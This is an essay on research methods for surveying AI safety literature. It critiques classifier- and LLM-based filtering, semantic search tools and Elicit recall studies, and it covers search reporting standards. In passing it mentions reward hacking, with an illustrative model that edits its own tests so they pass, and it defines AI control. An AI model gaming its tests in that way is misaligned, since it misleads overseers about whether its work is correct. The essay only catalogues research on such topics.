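Keyword searches and citation chases can miss relevant work without the reviewer noticing. Enumeration guards against this by covering one source completely. The reviewer first collects every item the source holds for a period, whatever words it uses, then decides which are relevant. A person can read through a list of a few hundred forum posts, but a program has to do most of the sorting when there are tens of thousands of papers. The program can be a classifier, which learns from examples that people have labelled, or a large language model that follows written instructions.

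The reviewer still has the rejected items and can go back to them, which is a big advantage over a search string. The main difficulty is that relevant items are rare. Suppose a source holds 50,000 papers, of which 1,000 are relevant. A filter that accepts 90% of the relevant papers and 2% of the others returns 900 relevant papers and 980 irrelevant ones, so its precision is only 48%.

Three maps of AI safety research have worked this way.

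| | *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) | Shallow Review (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collected** | All arXiv papers in cs.AI | 55,794 papers from three conferences | About 3,300 links from many sources |
| **Filter** | A classifier trained on known alignment papers | A language model reading titles and abstracts | A language model, then people |
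| **Kept** | 4,621 | 2,328 | About 800, including some added by hand |
| **Accuracy reported** | AUC of 0.75, but no precision | None | None, but the team noticed "systematic omissions" |

### A classifier trained on older bibliographies

*Understanding AI alignment research* could list the Alignment Forum's posts directly. It downloaded them through GreaterWrong on 21 March 2022 and excluded meet-up announcements, which left 2,138. It had no equivalent list for arXiv, so it started from the 2020 TAI Safety Bibliographic Database and added papers from two other bibliographies, papers mentioned in an alignment research newsletter, and others its team had identified. This gave 707 arXiv papers.

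The number of forum posts rose each year, but the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019. The main bibliography dated from 2020, so the team suspected they had missed newer papers and trained a classifier to look for them.

The team used the 707 known papers (level-0) as examples of alignment research. For contrast, it used 1,679 arXiv papers that the level-0 papers cited but that weren't in the collection (level-1). A model called SPECTER turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding. The team then trained a logistic regression classifier to separate the two groups, using 80% of the papers for training and the other 20% for testing. The classifier gave each paper a score from 0 to 100%.

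On the test papers, the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75. This means it had a 75% chance of giving a randomly chosen level-0 paper a higher score than a randomly chosen level-1 paper. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect classifier 100%.

This performance is moderate, though the team calls it good. The test was quite hard, because papers that alignment researchers cite are often close to alignment themselves. The team also tested the classifier on 1,000 quantum physics papers, which it reliably rejected, but that test was very easy. Most cs.AI papers are closer to alignment than quantum physics is, but further from it than the level-1 papers are, so a random sample of cs.AI papers, labelled by hand, would have been a better test than either.

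The team then downloaded and scored every paper in cs.AI. Most scored near 0%, with a smaller group near 100%. After looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and inspecting individual papers, the team set the cut-off at 75% and added the 4,621 papers above it.

#### How many of the 4,621 were relevant?

The paper gives no precision figure, and one can't be calculated from an AUC alone, so readers outside the team can't tell what share of the papers the classifier accepted was really about alignment. About 30% of the papers used to train and test the classifier were level-0. The share of alignment papers in cs.AI was surely much lower, so false positives would make up more of what the classifier accepted there.

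The classifier's additions outnumber the original 707 papers by more than six to one, so any analysis of the enlarged arXiv collection mostly covers papers the classifier selected.

Someone could have measured precision in an afternoon by reading a random sample of 100 added abstracts. If they had judged 60 of them relevant, the estimate would have been 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%, or between 2,300 and 3,200 relevant additions.

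After the team added the new papers, the arXiv count rose as fast as the forum count, as the team had expected. The team was probably right that the fall after 2019 was an artefact, given the age of the main bibliography. But the new curve is weaker evidence of growth than it looks, because false positives also increase when a category grows. If a classifier wrongly accepts 5% of papers, and the category grows from 2,000 papers a year to 10,000, the classifier adds 500 irrelevant papers a year instead of 100. To measure growth, the team would have needed to check a sample from each year for false positives.

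The team also checked that the added papers didn't disrupt the five clusters it had found in the original collection. This is weak evidence that they are relevant, because the classifier had selected papers whose embeddings resembled those of papers already in the collection.

#### What the seeds passed on

A classifier learns what counts as "alignment" from its training examples, which came largely from three bibliographies and a newsletter. The most prolific authors in the collection, with over 60 items each, include Sergey Levine, who works mainly on robot learning, and forum authors such as Stuart Armstrong and Scott Garrabrant. "Robot" and "imitation learning" are among the most common terms in one of the five clusters. A classifier trained on such examples may well accept ordinary papers on robot learning and give low scores to safety topics missing from the bibliographies.

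The contrasting examples may also include relevant papers. If the bibliographies overlooked an alignment paper that one of the 707 known papers cited, that paper would be in level-1, and the classifier would learn to reject the kind of paper the team wanted to find. It is unclear how often this happened, but it probably affected older papers more than recent ones, because most of the known papers were too old to cite work from 2021. A reviewer who copies this design should first read the contrasting examples and remove or relabel any that are relevant.

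The classifier also could not find safety papers listed only under other categories, because the team searched only cs.AI. The team says most alignment papers on arXiv are in cs.AI but gives no figure. Its own paper has cs.CY as its primary category, so the same procedure would find it only if the team had cross-listed it to cs.AI.

Counting how many of the 707 known papers were in cs.AI could have shown how much this mattered. If 450 had been, even a perfect classifier run on that category would have had a recall of about 64%. Running it on all six categories where safety papers tend to appear would raise the maximum recall but also add many more irrelevant papers to reject.

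#### What became of the dataset

Volunteers at StampyAI, the group behind the website AI Safety Info, now maintain the collection as the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. Its sources now include Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, OpenAI's research pages and two DeepMind blogs, which a reviewer would otherwise have to collect separately.

The later dataset is more selective about LessWrong posts than the original, though. The 2022 collection included over 28,000 of them as a baseline for comparison. One version of the later dataset has only 14,271 items in total, because it takes "selected posts" from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its description doesn't say how the volunteers select them, but it does warn that the LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk.

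A reviewer can use the dataset to find seed papers or to test a search string on full texts. It can't show that nobody on LessWrong has discussed a topic, because the volunteers may have left out the relevant post. Before using it, the reviewer should check the date of the newest item from each source, since one scraper may have stopped working while the others continued.

Later projects can inherit these omissions. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database of papers. Its author wrote in a comment that the StampyAI dataset was the starting point for adding forum posts and blogs.

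### A language model reads three conferences

A reviewer can describe the topic to a language model in words instead of labelling hundreds of examples. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify every paper accepted at the three large machine learning conferences (ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025). The model used the title and abstract to put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as safety, then gave each of these one of 17 narrower labels.

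The list of accepted papers is fixed, so this project has no equivalent of the cs.AI problem. Every paper from the three conferences was read. Any mistakes come from the model, the instructions or short abstracts.

The project reports no test of precision or recall. The team revised the instructions until the results seemed fair by its own criteria, and published them with the model's reasoning for every safety paper. Readers can easily use this material to check the results themselves.

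The 2019 results are somewhat reassuring about precision. The model labelled only nine of that year's 2,701 papers as safety, so it wrongly accepted at most 0.3% of the total. The same rate in 2026 would produce about 40 false positives among the 999 papers labelled as safety. The true rate may be higher in 2026 because more papers, such as those on training language models to follow instructions, are now close to the boundary.

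Recall is more doubtful, especially for the early years. The team called the safety class "frontier & misalignment", terms that suit recent work better than older work. The model found only 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, even though adversarial robustness was already a popular subject at these conferences, so most robustness papers must have gone into other classes. That boundary is defensible, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, whose largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, drew it very differently.

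The boundary affects the project's main result, that safety's share of accepted papers grew about 25-fold, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Because the model found so few safety papers in 2019, even a few misses that year would change the multiple a lot. If it had missed nine safety papers in 2019 and none in 2026, the true growth would be about 12-fold. The growth is large either way, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

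#### Nine papers on control

The project counts only nine papers on control and five on model organisms, and describes both topics as nearly absent from conference proceedings. Control means safely getting useful work from an AI system even if it is trying to cause harm, for example by having a weaker but trusted system check its actions. A funder might conclude from these figures that both topics badly need researchers.

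Some of the shortage is real, but it may exist only at these conferences. The project warns that its counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work. The Shallow Review lists 22 outputs in its control category for a single year. That is more than twice what the conference project found in eight years, although the two define the topic separately and the Shallow Review includes informal work.

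The labels probably account for some of the shortage too. The 17 counts add up to 2,328, so each paper has only one label, even though several labels overlap. A paper in which one model watches another for sabotage could count as control or as monitoring, which has 53 papers. A paper that trains a deceptive model to study it could count as model organisms or as "scheming and deception", which has 34. If ten of those 34 also used model organisms, the model organisms count would triple from five to 15.

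The model may also have missed control papers one step earlier, because any it put into the reliability class never reached the stage where they could get the control label.

A reviewer can separate these explanations with a list of, say, 20 known papers on control, taken from a source other than the project's data. The reviewer first looks up how many of them the three conferences accepted. If they accepted three, the low count mainly reflects where people publish. If they accepted 12 but only four have the control label, the low count is mainly due to labeling. The reviewer should also search the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers for phrases such as "AI control" and "model organism" and read any matches that have other labels.

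Letting each paper have several labels would avoid part of this problem. The label counts would then add up to more than the number of papers, which is awkward for a chart, but gaps would be much easier to find.

#### Letting people settle the definition first

*How we define AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), describes a slower approach. ETO is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET staff labelled research articles by hand using a draft definition of AI safety, which they revised over several rounds. ETO then built a classifier from their labels.

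Human labels are useful even if a language model will do the final sorting. If two people separately label the same 100 papers and disagree on 15, the definition is too vague to expect a model to apply it consistently. Papers they agree on can then serve as a test for the model, provided nobody used those papers to improve the instructions.

### The Shallow Review: people, lists and a filter

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety draws on a wider range of sources than either of the other maps. Its 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected all Alignment Forum posts and all LessWrong posts under "AI". As described earlier, they also searched arXiv for three phrases and looked for papers by about 120 researchers. Their other sources were several people's lists of links, a year of reading Twitter, and the pages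 of some conferences and workshops.

#### Searching by author

An author search doesn't depend on a paper's vocabulary, but someone still has to screen the results. arXiv matches on names, so a search for a common name also returns papers by other people who share it. Most researchers also write about subjects other than AI safety.

The bigger problem is who gets onto the list. The conference project looked for links between safety papers and a list of known safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers it could check had such a link (16%). A list of well-known safety researchers is likely to come mainly from those organisations, so it could miss most of the safety papers at the big conferences. Some of those papers wouldn't matter to the Shallow Review, which concentrates on preventing harm from future general-purpose systems. Others would be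 by people the team had never heard of.

A reviewer can estimate the coverage of a list of authors by comparing it with the results of another search method. If a keyword search finds 300 relevant papers and 90 have an author on the list, the list covers about 30% of the papers that the keywords find. Adding the authors who appear most often in the other 210 papers will improve coverage more than adding further colleagues of the people already listed.

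#### Searching by curated list

The team also used lists of links by Gasteiger, Paleka, Lenz and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a regular newsletter on AI. A curated list takes little effort to search and usually has high precision, because someone has already read the items and thought them worth mentioning.

Such a list reflects one person's reading, and its compiler rarely states what it leaves out. As with expert advice, lists from one circle may share the same gaps, so a list by someone from a neighbouring field would add more than another from the same circle.

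#### What the language model left out

The team first collected links by hand throughout the year and skimmed papers. Once it had around 300 links, it built programs to collect the rest and used language models to extract details, filter the links for relevance and sort them into research agendas. It gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely.

Even so, the filter had "systematic omissions", and the team ended up reclassifying the links by hand. They worked from a list that a language model had already filtered, though with cautious settings, so they would not have recovered any papers the model had wrongly discarded.

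The *Methodology* page doesn't specify which kinds of work the filter omitted, and that would be the most useful thing to know. A filter that drops 10% of relevant papers at random shrinks every topic a little, but if the dropped papers are all informal essays on theory, a whole topic can vanish while overall recall is still 90%.

The team says that experienced users know about "LLM laziness" but that nobody seems to have studied it properly. The term usually refers to a model that does part of a long task and then stops or skips ahead. A reviewer can guard against this by giving the model one item at a time and checking that it returns a decision for each. If there are 3,300 links and only 3,260 decisions, the model has skipped 40.

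To catch bad decisions, which counting misses, the reviewer can test the filter on known relevant items of different kinds, such as conference papers, forum essays and company notes. If it accepts all ten conference papers but only six of ten forum essays, it needs different instructions for essays, or a person should read all the essays. It's also better to let the filter mark items "unsure" and send them to a person than to force a yes or no.

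Language models can also introduce errors into the items they keep. After the review came out, someone from AE Studio, a company whose work it covers, commented that the three papers listed for the company had correct links but seemingly invented titles, and that a listed critique didn't appear to exist. Ten early readers had already seen the draft, and the team had asked 50 researchers for quick comments on the parts they knew. Using a program to copy each title from the linked page would avoid most such errors.

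#### How many links?

The *Methodology* page gives different totals in different places. In one, it reports that about 700 of the "2000+" links in the raw scrape made it into the review. Elsewhere, it reports more than 3,000 scraped links, 3,300 candidates in the stored data, and about 800 links in the finished review.

The figures probably describe different moments. "More than 3,000" and 3,300 could be a rounded and a more exact count of the same candidates, and "2000+" could be an earlier count that nobody updated. The difference between 700 and 800 could be links that people added by hand after the scrape; according to the page, there were many of these. Anyone who needs the exact figures can count the stored links.

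The team kept 35% of what it collected if we use the figures 700 of 2,000, and 21% if we use 700 of 3,300.

Comparing editions is an even riskier way to measure how fast the field is growing. The total rose from about 300 links in the 2024 edition to about 800 a year later. The team attributes the rise both to looking harder and to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20% a year. At that rate, growth would account for only about 60 of the 500 extra links. Growth could explain more if the number of papers is rising faster than the field as a whole. Safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, but even a doubling would account for only 300 of the extra links.

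#### Work since November 2025

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026. If the team keeps to the same annual window, the next one won't be complete until after November. The team has warned that the field will eventually be too large to list by hand at this level of detail, even with help from language models.

In the meantime, a reviewer has to collect newer work separately. *The Guardrail*, a free website that filters new arXiv papers for AI safety, is useful as an alert service. Its author says that the relevance scores include false positives and false negatives, and said at launch that the only conferences it covered were NeurIPS and ICLR. A reviewer who wants to report a gap in the literature should still download the year's arXiv records and run a filter that lets them inspect the rejected papers.

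## Semantic search tools: what they find and whether the search can be repeated

Downloading a source and filtering it can take days and usually requires some programming. A semantic search tool takes minutes, because somebody else has already collected the texts and the reviewer only has to describe the topic or paste in a relevant paper. It can also find work that uses vocabulary the reviewer doesn't know. However, it is hard for the reviewer to explain what the tool searched, and for other people to get the same results.

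### How the tools measure closeness

Like the 2022 classifier, these tools use an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. The same model turns the reviewer's query into a list of the same length, and the tool returns the texts whose lists are closest to the query's list.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*, each containing *n* numbers, the formula is:

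```
similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ... + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Here |a| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the similarity depend only on the directions of the lists. A similarity of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Some tools instead report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

Three made-up numbers per text are enough for an example:

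- The query "reward hacking": (3, 1, 0)
- A post about a model that edits its own tests so that they pass: (2, 1, 0)
- A paper on lining up DNA sequences: (0, 1, 3)

For the query and the post, the top of the fraction is 3×2 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 7, and the lengths are √10 and √5, so the similarity is 7/√50, or 0.99. For the query and the DNA paper, it is 1/10, or 0.10. The post ranks first even if it never uses the phrase "reward hacking". Its numbers resemble the query's because the embedding model has learned from a lot of text that people write about the two topics in similar ways.

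Every text has some similarity to every query, so a semantic search produces a ranked list that continues until the tool cuts it off, whereas a keyword search can return nothing. The similar-document tool described in *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* always returns 100 matches. If nobody has written about a topic, the reviewer still gets 100 posts and has to read them to discover that none is relevant.

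Recall depends heavily on how many results a reviewer screens. The company Elicit tested its AI research assistant's search on 5,486 biomedical questions for which experts had picked out useful papers. On average, the first 10 results contained 39% of those papers, the first 50 contained 60%, and the first 200 contained 71%. A reviewer can choose a stopping point by checking where known relevant papers rank. A fixed similarity score is less useful as a cutoff, because a score of 0.6 may indicate a close match with one embedding model and a poor match with another.

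Long texts cause another problem. The similar-document tool splits each text into chunks of about 360 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then averages the chunks' embeddings into one. In the example above, a text with nine chunks like the DNA paper and one chunk that matched the query exactly would have an average of (0.3, 1, 2.7). Its similarity to the query would be 0.21, so a long post with one section on reward hacking could rank low in the results. *Hierarchical Embeddings for Text Search*, which explains how the website Gwern.net finds related pages, likewise says that its method works well for whole documents but can't find a passage inside one.

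### Three tools built for this literature

**Scry**, which ExoPriors launched around the end of 2025, covers LessWrong, arXiv and many other sources. *Show LW*, one of its launch posts, explains that Scry combines embeddings with SQL, the standard database query language. So a reviewer can limit a search by source, date or author before ranking the results by meaning. Most users paste a long prompt into Claude, which writes the queries.

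A copy of this prompt from January 2026, on ExoPriors' *Ask unprecedentedly nuanced questions* page, lists about 60 million items. They include 2.9 million arXiv papers and 50,000 LessWrong posts, of which about 4,000 carry the Alignment Forum marker that the public copy from May 2026 lacks. To use this marker in Scry, the reviewer first saves a description of the topic under a name, then runs something like this:

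```sql
SELECT title, original_author, base_score,
       embedding <=> @p_8f3a1c2d_reward_hacking AS distance
FROM mv_lesswrong_posts
WHERE is_af = true
ORDER BY distance
LIMIT 100;
```

The symbol `<=>` stands for cosine distance, so the closest posts come first.

Scry has some limits that are easy to overlook. Its ready-made table of forum comments contains only those with a score above 10. The basic text search returns at most 100 rows, and ExoPriors tells users to switch to a different function when completeness matters. The prompt gives the number of embeddings as about 15 million, while *Announcing Scry*, the launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives it as 23 million. Either way, most of the 60 million items have no embedding, so a search by meaning can't find them, though a word search in SQL still can.

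*Announcing Scry* suggests using exhaustive searches as negative evidence, for example to show that nobody on Hacker News has mentioned a particular combination of topics. SQL suits this purpose better than embeddings because a word search over a fixed table can return no results. A word search still misses people who discussed the topics in other words.

The comments on that post also show why a reviewer should check the queries that Claude writes. Someone asked how well the forum represents its community, and the answer was that 99% of tagged posts, weighted by karma, were about AI. Another reader pointed out that none of the four top posts of all time was about AI. The developer replied that the data was fine and Claude had made a mistake. Saving the SQL along with the question would let another person find such an error.

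**The search over every LessWrong post** is simpler. The user pastes in a draft or a query, and the tool ranks posts using the embedding model qwen3-embedding-8b. *Semantic search over every LessWrong post*, which announced the tool, describes a test search using its own text as the query. The top result was the announcement of the similar-document tool, which another LessWrong user had already built. A researcher with a new idea would want to find this kind of overlap before starting work.

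**The similar-document tool** takes the address of a post on LessWrong or Substack, a newsletter platform, and searches about 372,000 texts for related ones. The texts are 36,220 LessWrong posts, 289,721 comments, a few thousand quick takes, and 40,289 posts from 173 Substack publications. The public version needs an existing post to start from, but the developer has a private version that accepts free text.

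The tool's collection leaves out LessWrong items with less than 5 karma. Judging by the fuller copy from May 2026, this filter removed about a fifth of the posts and two-thirds of the comments. The filter makes the results more pleasant to read, but it can hide a newcomer's post from a reviewer looking for gaps.

| | Scry | LessWrong post search | Similar-document tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | About 60 million items from many sites, as of January 2026 | LessWrong posts | 372,000 texts from LessWrong and Substack |
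| **Updated** | Continuously | Every few hours | 19 April, presumably 2026 |
| **Main exclusions** | Items without embeddings; in one table, comments scoring 10 or less | Other sites, and apparently comments | Forum items below 5 karma; arXiv and company pages |

Scry was still running in September 2026, when its developer said that it had added company sites, OpenAlex and 90 million full-text papers. The January figures are out of date, so a reviewer should query the database for current counts. It is unclear whether the two smaller tools still work, and the LessWrong post search has moved to a new web address at least once. A reviewer can check whether either is still being updated by searching for the exact titles of a post from the past week and one from 2015. If only the older post appears, the updates have probably stopped.

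### How much do research assistants find?

Nobody seems to have published a recall figure for any of these three tools. General research assistants have been tested more, mostly in medicine, where testers can compare the results with a completed review.

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the paid version of Elicit on four health reviews. They turned each review's question into a query. Elicit picked the 500 papers it ranked most relevant from Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine with over 126 million papers, and screened them against criteria the researchers had adjusted to match the original review. Lau and Golder compared the accepted papers with those in the original review and asked the original reviewers whether any new ones qualified.

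| Review topic | Relevant papers found by Elicit | Recall | Precision after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 16 of 58 | 27.6% | 42.1% |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity schemes | 13 of 51 | 25.5% | 43.3% |
| Drugs used in fertility treatment | 36 of 52 | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Breast reconstruction | 16 of 45 | 35.6% | 35.6% |

Elicit's recall averaged 39.5%, against 94.5% for the original reviews' searches. The second figure is inflated because most of the papers in the test set came from the original reviews, and papers that both methods missed were not counted. Even so, Elicit missed 125 of the 195 papers in the original reviews.

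Of these 125 missing papers, 91 were not among the 500, and Elicit's screening rejected the other 34. A reviewer who had read all 500 by hand would have found 104 of the 195, or 53%. Semantic Scholar held 76 of the 91, so the main problem was the ranking or the cut-off rather than gaps in the index.

Elicit saves a lot of reading, but mostly because it screens the papers it finds. Before screening, its lists of 500 averaged about 29 papers known to be relevant, or roughly 6%. Lau and Golder are impressed by Elicit's average precision of 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the original searches, but they measured Elicit's precision after screening and the original searches' precision before it.

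When screening papers for the physical activity review, Elicit also accepted nine from before 2015 even though the criteria excluded them. It gave two copies of the same paper different scores and accepted only one.

All four reviews were on health topics. The fertility review, which covered a well-defined type of treatment, had by far the best recall, and the two public health reviews, which involved vaguer concepts, had the worst. Much of AI safety has similarly vague concepts, so I expect recall there to be closer to 25% than to 69%, although four reviews are too few to be sure. Semantic Scholar also focuses on papers, so a search through it would miss most forum posts.

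#### A later claim of 95%

Elicit has changed since those tests, which took place in February and March 2025. The company now says that a single Elicit semantic search retrieves 95% of the studies in completed reviews. Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, a team from Elicit and the drug company Pfizer, give the details in a conference abstract, *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*. They entered the titles of 888 reviews from Cochrane, a respected publisher of health reviews, and checked how many of the 7,532 included studies Elicit found.

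This test was much larger than Lau and Golder's, but probably easier. It counted only studies with a DOI, which leaves out some of the obscure reports that are hardest to find. Its queries were the titles of finished reviews, whose authors already knew the literature. Most importantly, the abstract doesn't give the number of results counted per search. Elicit can now gather up to 40,000 papers, and a list of thousands of results is much more likely to include the eight or nine relevant studies (the average here) than a list of 500.

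Elicit's own test on biomedical questions gave 71% at 200 results, and the company acknowledges that its results may not carry over to other fields. That test also compared several search systems:

| System | Recall in first 50 results | Recall in first 200 results |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| OpenAlex, keywords | 47.4% | 63.0% |
| Google Scholar | 40.6% | 50.2% |
| Semantic Scholar | 39.7% | 53.5% |
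| OpenAlex, semantic | 29.9% | Not available |

OpenAlex's keyword search did much better than its semantic search. The comparison is imperfect because Claude wrote the keyword queries and the semantic search failed on about a tenth of the questions. But it shows that semantic search isn't automatically better than keyword search, even with the same provider.

#### Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches the web in several steps and writes a report with references. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested how many expert-cited papers seven of these agents could find. The best had a recall of 20.9%. The best of three newer agents reached 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered precision.

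These figures may understate how well the tools perform. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that a human reference list is a poor standard, because people often cite papers for reasons other than their topic. An agent that leaves out such papers gets a lower recall score, even though the reviewer was not looking for them.

The same paper presents a system that reads a whole paper and repeatedly follows its references. The system's reported recall is about ten times that of simple keyword searches. Much of this improvement could come from following references, which the keyword searches didn't do. The system also needs a paper to start from, which a reviewer with an entirely new topic won't have.

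Results in medicine are also discouraging. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked agents to find the papers behind an existing review of heart muscle measurements, but the agents missed references or made them up. They also cite a systematic review by Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, as finding that searches by language models missed 68% to 96% of relevant studies. The models in that review are now old, and recall may well have improved, but the invented references are a good reason to open every paper an agent lists.

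### Why a repeated search gives different results

Even if the embedding model stays the same, new texts can push old ones off a ranked list. Suppose a tool returns the top 100 posts, and in March a relevant one is in 97th place. By September, people have written five posts that are closer to the query, so the old post is now 102nd and no longer appears. A date limit can bring it back only if it applies before the ranking, because removing newer posts from the 100 results just shortens the list. Scry's SQL can apply the limit first, but many simpler tools can't.

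A new embedding model can reorder all the search results. Scry's database still has a column for older OpenAI embeddings, which have 3,072 numbers each, but its standard embeddings now come from Voyage and have 2,048. A reviewer who saved only the embedding of an old query couldn't compare it with the new ones. Saving the query's text is better, though it still won't reproduce the old ranking.

Reviewers who use a commercial assistant may not know which model it ran. Lau and Golder say that Elicit used GPT-3, but *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a review that used Elicit later in 2025, names the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families. Elicit chose the model for each task, and the reviewers could not control the choice.

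Language models can also give different answers when nothing else changes. Romanov and colleagues asked seven models to extract particular facts from the same 18 papers five times, with the same instructions each time. About 19% of the answers were right in some runs and wrong in others. Those models were given the papers, and an agent that also chooses its own searches has more opportunities to vary. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that combining several deep-research runs roughly doubled the literature they covered. It is therefore worth running an agent several times, because a single run gives a poor idea of what exists.

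These changes are hard to diagnose when a tool doesn't disclose what it covers. Elicit shows its screening criteria and scores, but Lau and Golder note that it doesn't show the query it sends to Semantic Scholar. Undermind, another research assistant, also gives no search strategy that a reviewer could report. The similar-document tool lists only a few of its 173 Substack publications. If a paper is missing from the results, the reviewer can't tell whether the tool ranked it too low or never had it.

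Elicit itself says semantic search is "less transparent and reproducible" than keyword search, and now offers both. Another person can see a keyword query and run it again, but the results may change as the index grows, so Elicit's description of its keyword searches as "100% reproducible" is too strong.

#### A semantic search that can be repeated

A reviewer who needs a repeatable search can avoid these problems by taking a saved collection, such as the LessWrong copy from May 2026, and embedding it with a model that anyone can download. The LessWrong post search uses a model from the Qwen3 family, which, as Willison points out in *Qwen3 Embedding*, has an open licence. The smallest version is a 639 MB file and represents each text as 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, one embedding for each post in the LessWrong copy would take about 190 MB.

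The reviewer can then share the collection, the embeddings, the model version and the queries. Anyone who compares every post with the same query should get almost the same ranking. This takes some programming. The small model may also be worse than a commercial service at recognizing related work, so it needs testing on seed papers too.

For sources with ordinary keyword search, such as arXiv, a language model can write the search string instead of doing the search. Another person can then read the string, correct it and run it again, however the model came up with it. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tried this for 81 medical reviews, with an average recall of 62%, and 18 of the strings found none of the target papers. After the team improved the instructions for identifying the parts of each research question, recall rose to 87%, and only three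 strings found nothing. Those three failures are still worrying, but a reviewer with a seed set would notice them immediately.

### Using a semantic tool alone or as a supplement

Using a semantic search tool alone is easiest to justify when a reviewer wants to disprove a claimed gap in the literature. If someone proposes a project because nobody has tried it, one relevant paper is enough to show otherwise, whether or not the search can be repeated. A semantic tool alone is also easy to justify for a researcher who wants a few good papers to start reading.

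The case for replacing database searches with Elicit in a full review depends on Elicit finding close to 95% of relevant papers, as the company reports. Traditional searches miss papers too. The physical activity review searched 15 databases and missed a paper that Elicit found. The best-known evidence against Elicit comes from a version that could consider only 500 papers per search. If the 95% figure held for AI safety, searching the usual databases by hand would add little.

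I don't think a reviewer can assume yet that Elicit finds 95% of the relevant papers. That figure comes from a test in medicine that the company helped to run, and the independent results are much lower. A reviewer who reports a gap after an unsuccessful Elicit search is relying on the higher figure. If three papers on a topic exist, the chance of missing all three (again assuming independent misses) is about 22% with a recall of 39.5%, but about 1 in 8,000 with 95%.

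The evidence is better for using these tools to supplement other searches. Across the four health reviews, Elicit found 11 qualifying papers that the original searches had missed. Several of these weren't in the main databases, so a better search string would not have found them there. Lau and Golder also describe an earlier test from 2023, in which Elicit found only three of the 17 studies in a published review but also found three others that qualified. A tool with low recall can still be useful if it finds papers that the reviewer's other searches miss.

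*Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a 2026 review, used Elicit for a quick overview and planned conventional searches to extend it. In one search, Elicit ranked 5,000 records and passed 20 on for closer screening. A reviewer checked all 20, but this would not have caught a relevant paper among the other 4,980. Checking a random sample of the rejected records as well would have been useful.

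In AI safety, semantic search is probably most useful as a supplement to keyword search for topics without a settled name. After running the keyword searches, the reviewer can describe the topic in three or four ways, including one that uses the vocabulary of a neighbouring field, and read perhaps the top 100 results for each. Any relevant papers that the keywords missed can supply new search terms and starting points for citation chasing.

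A seed set can test the tool as it tests a search string. If 18 of 20 seeds appear in the first 200 results, the tool is doing well. If only eight do, its recall is about the same as in Lau and Golder's study. The seeds should include forum posts and company notes as well as papers, because a tool that finds every arXiv paper may not index any forum posts.

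## Documenting a search so that others can repeat it

By the end of a search, a reviewer may have run 30 queries on six sites, scrolled through three company indexes, written to ten researchers and pasted a paragraph into a semantic search tool. Reviewers usually describe all this in a few sentences. Medical librarians have written detailed guidance on what to include, but it is mainly for databases, so it needs some adapting for forums and company pages.

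### What PRISMA-S covers

PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is the most commonly used reporting guideline for systematic reviews. Its 2009 version required the full search strategy for only one database. *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page, 2022) states that reviewers should now report the strategy for every database, registry and website they searched.

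Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) provide the detailed checklist for searches in *PRISMA-S*. They reduced 405 possible items to 16 through expert surveys, a meeting and public comment. The checklist covers only reporting, so a poor search can satisfy all 16 items, but readers will at least be able to see why it was poor.

For websites, reviewers should list each address and state whether they used the site's own search box or a general search engine. If they used a search engine, they should mention any steps they took to avoid personalized results, such as opening a private browsing window. If they read only the first 50 results, they should say so and explain why. One of the checklist's model entries records the search terms, the number of results screened and the date "12/01/16", which could mean 12 January or 1 December. Writing the month as a word is safer.

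Reviewers who browse a site instead of searching it should describe how they browsed and what period they covered. On a company's research page, that includes how far back they loaded the list and whether they used a topic filter.

For citation searching, reviewers should name the index they used and cite the papers they started from. Rethlefsen and colleagues accept a single sentence saying that reviewers checked reference lists by hand, while the TARCiS statement also recommends reporting dates and the number of rounds. Reviewers who search forum posts should also say whether they followed links in the text.

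Nobody can repeat a conversation with an expert, so under the checklist reviewers should describe in as much detail as possible what they wanted to know, how they chose whom to contact and who supplied information. The number of replies also matters, because "We asked ten researchers and none knew of any work on X" is fairly strong evidence if all ten answered and very weak evidence if only two did.

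Reviewers should copy and paste every search string exactly as they ran it, and give the date of the last search for each source. Others can then use a date limit to search the same part of a database. For LessWrong or a company site, reviewers also need a snapshot.

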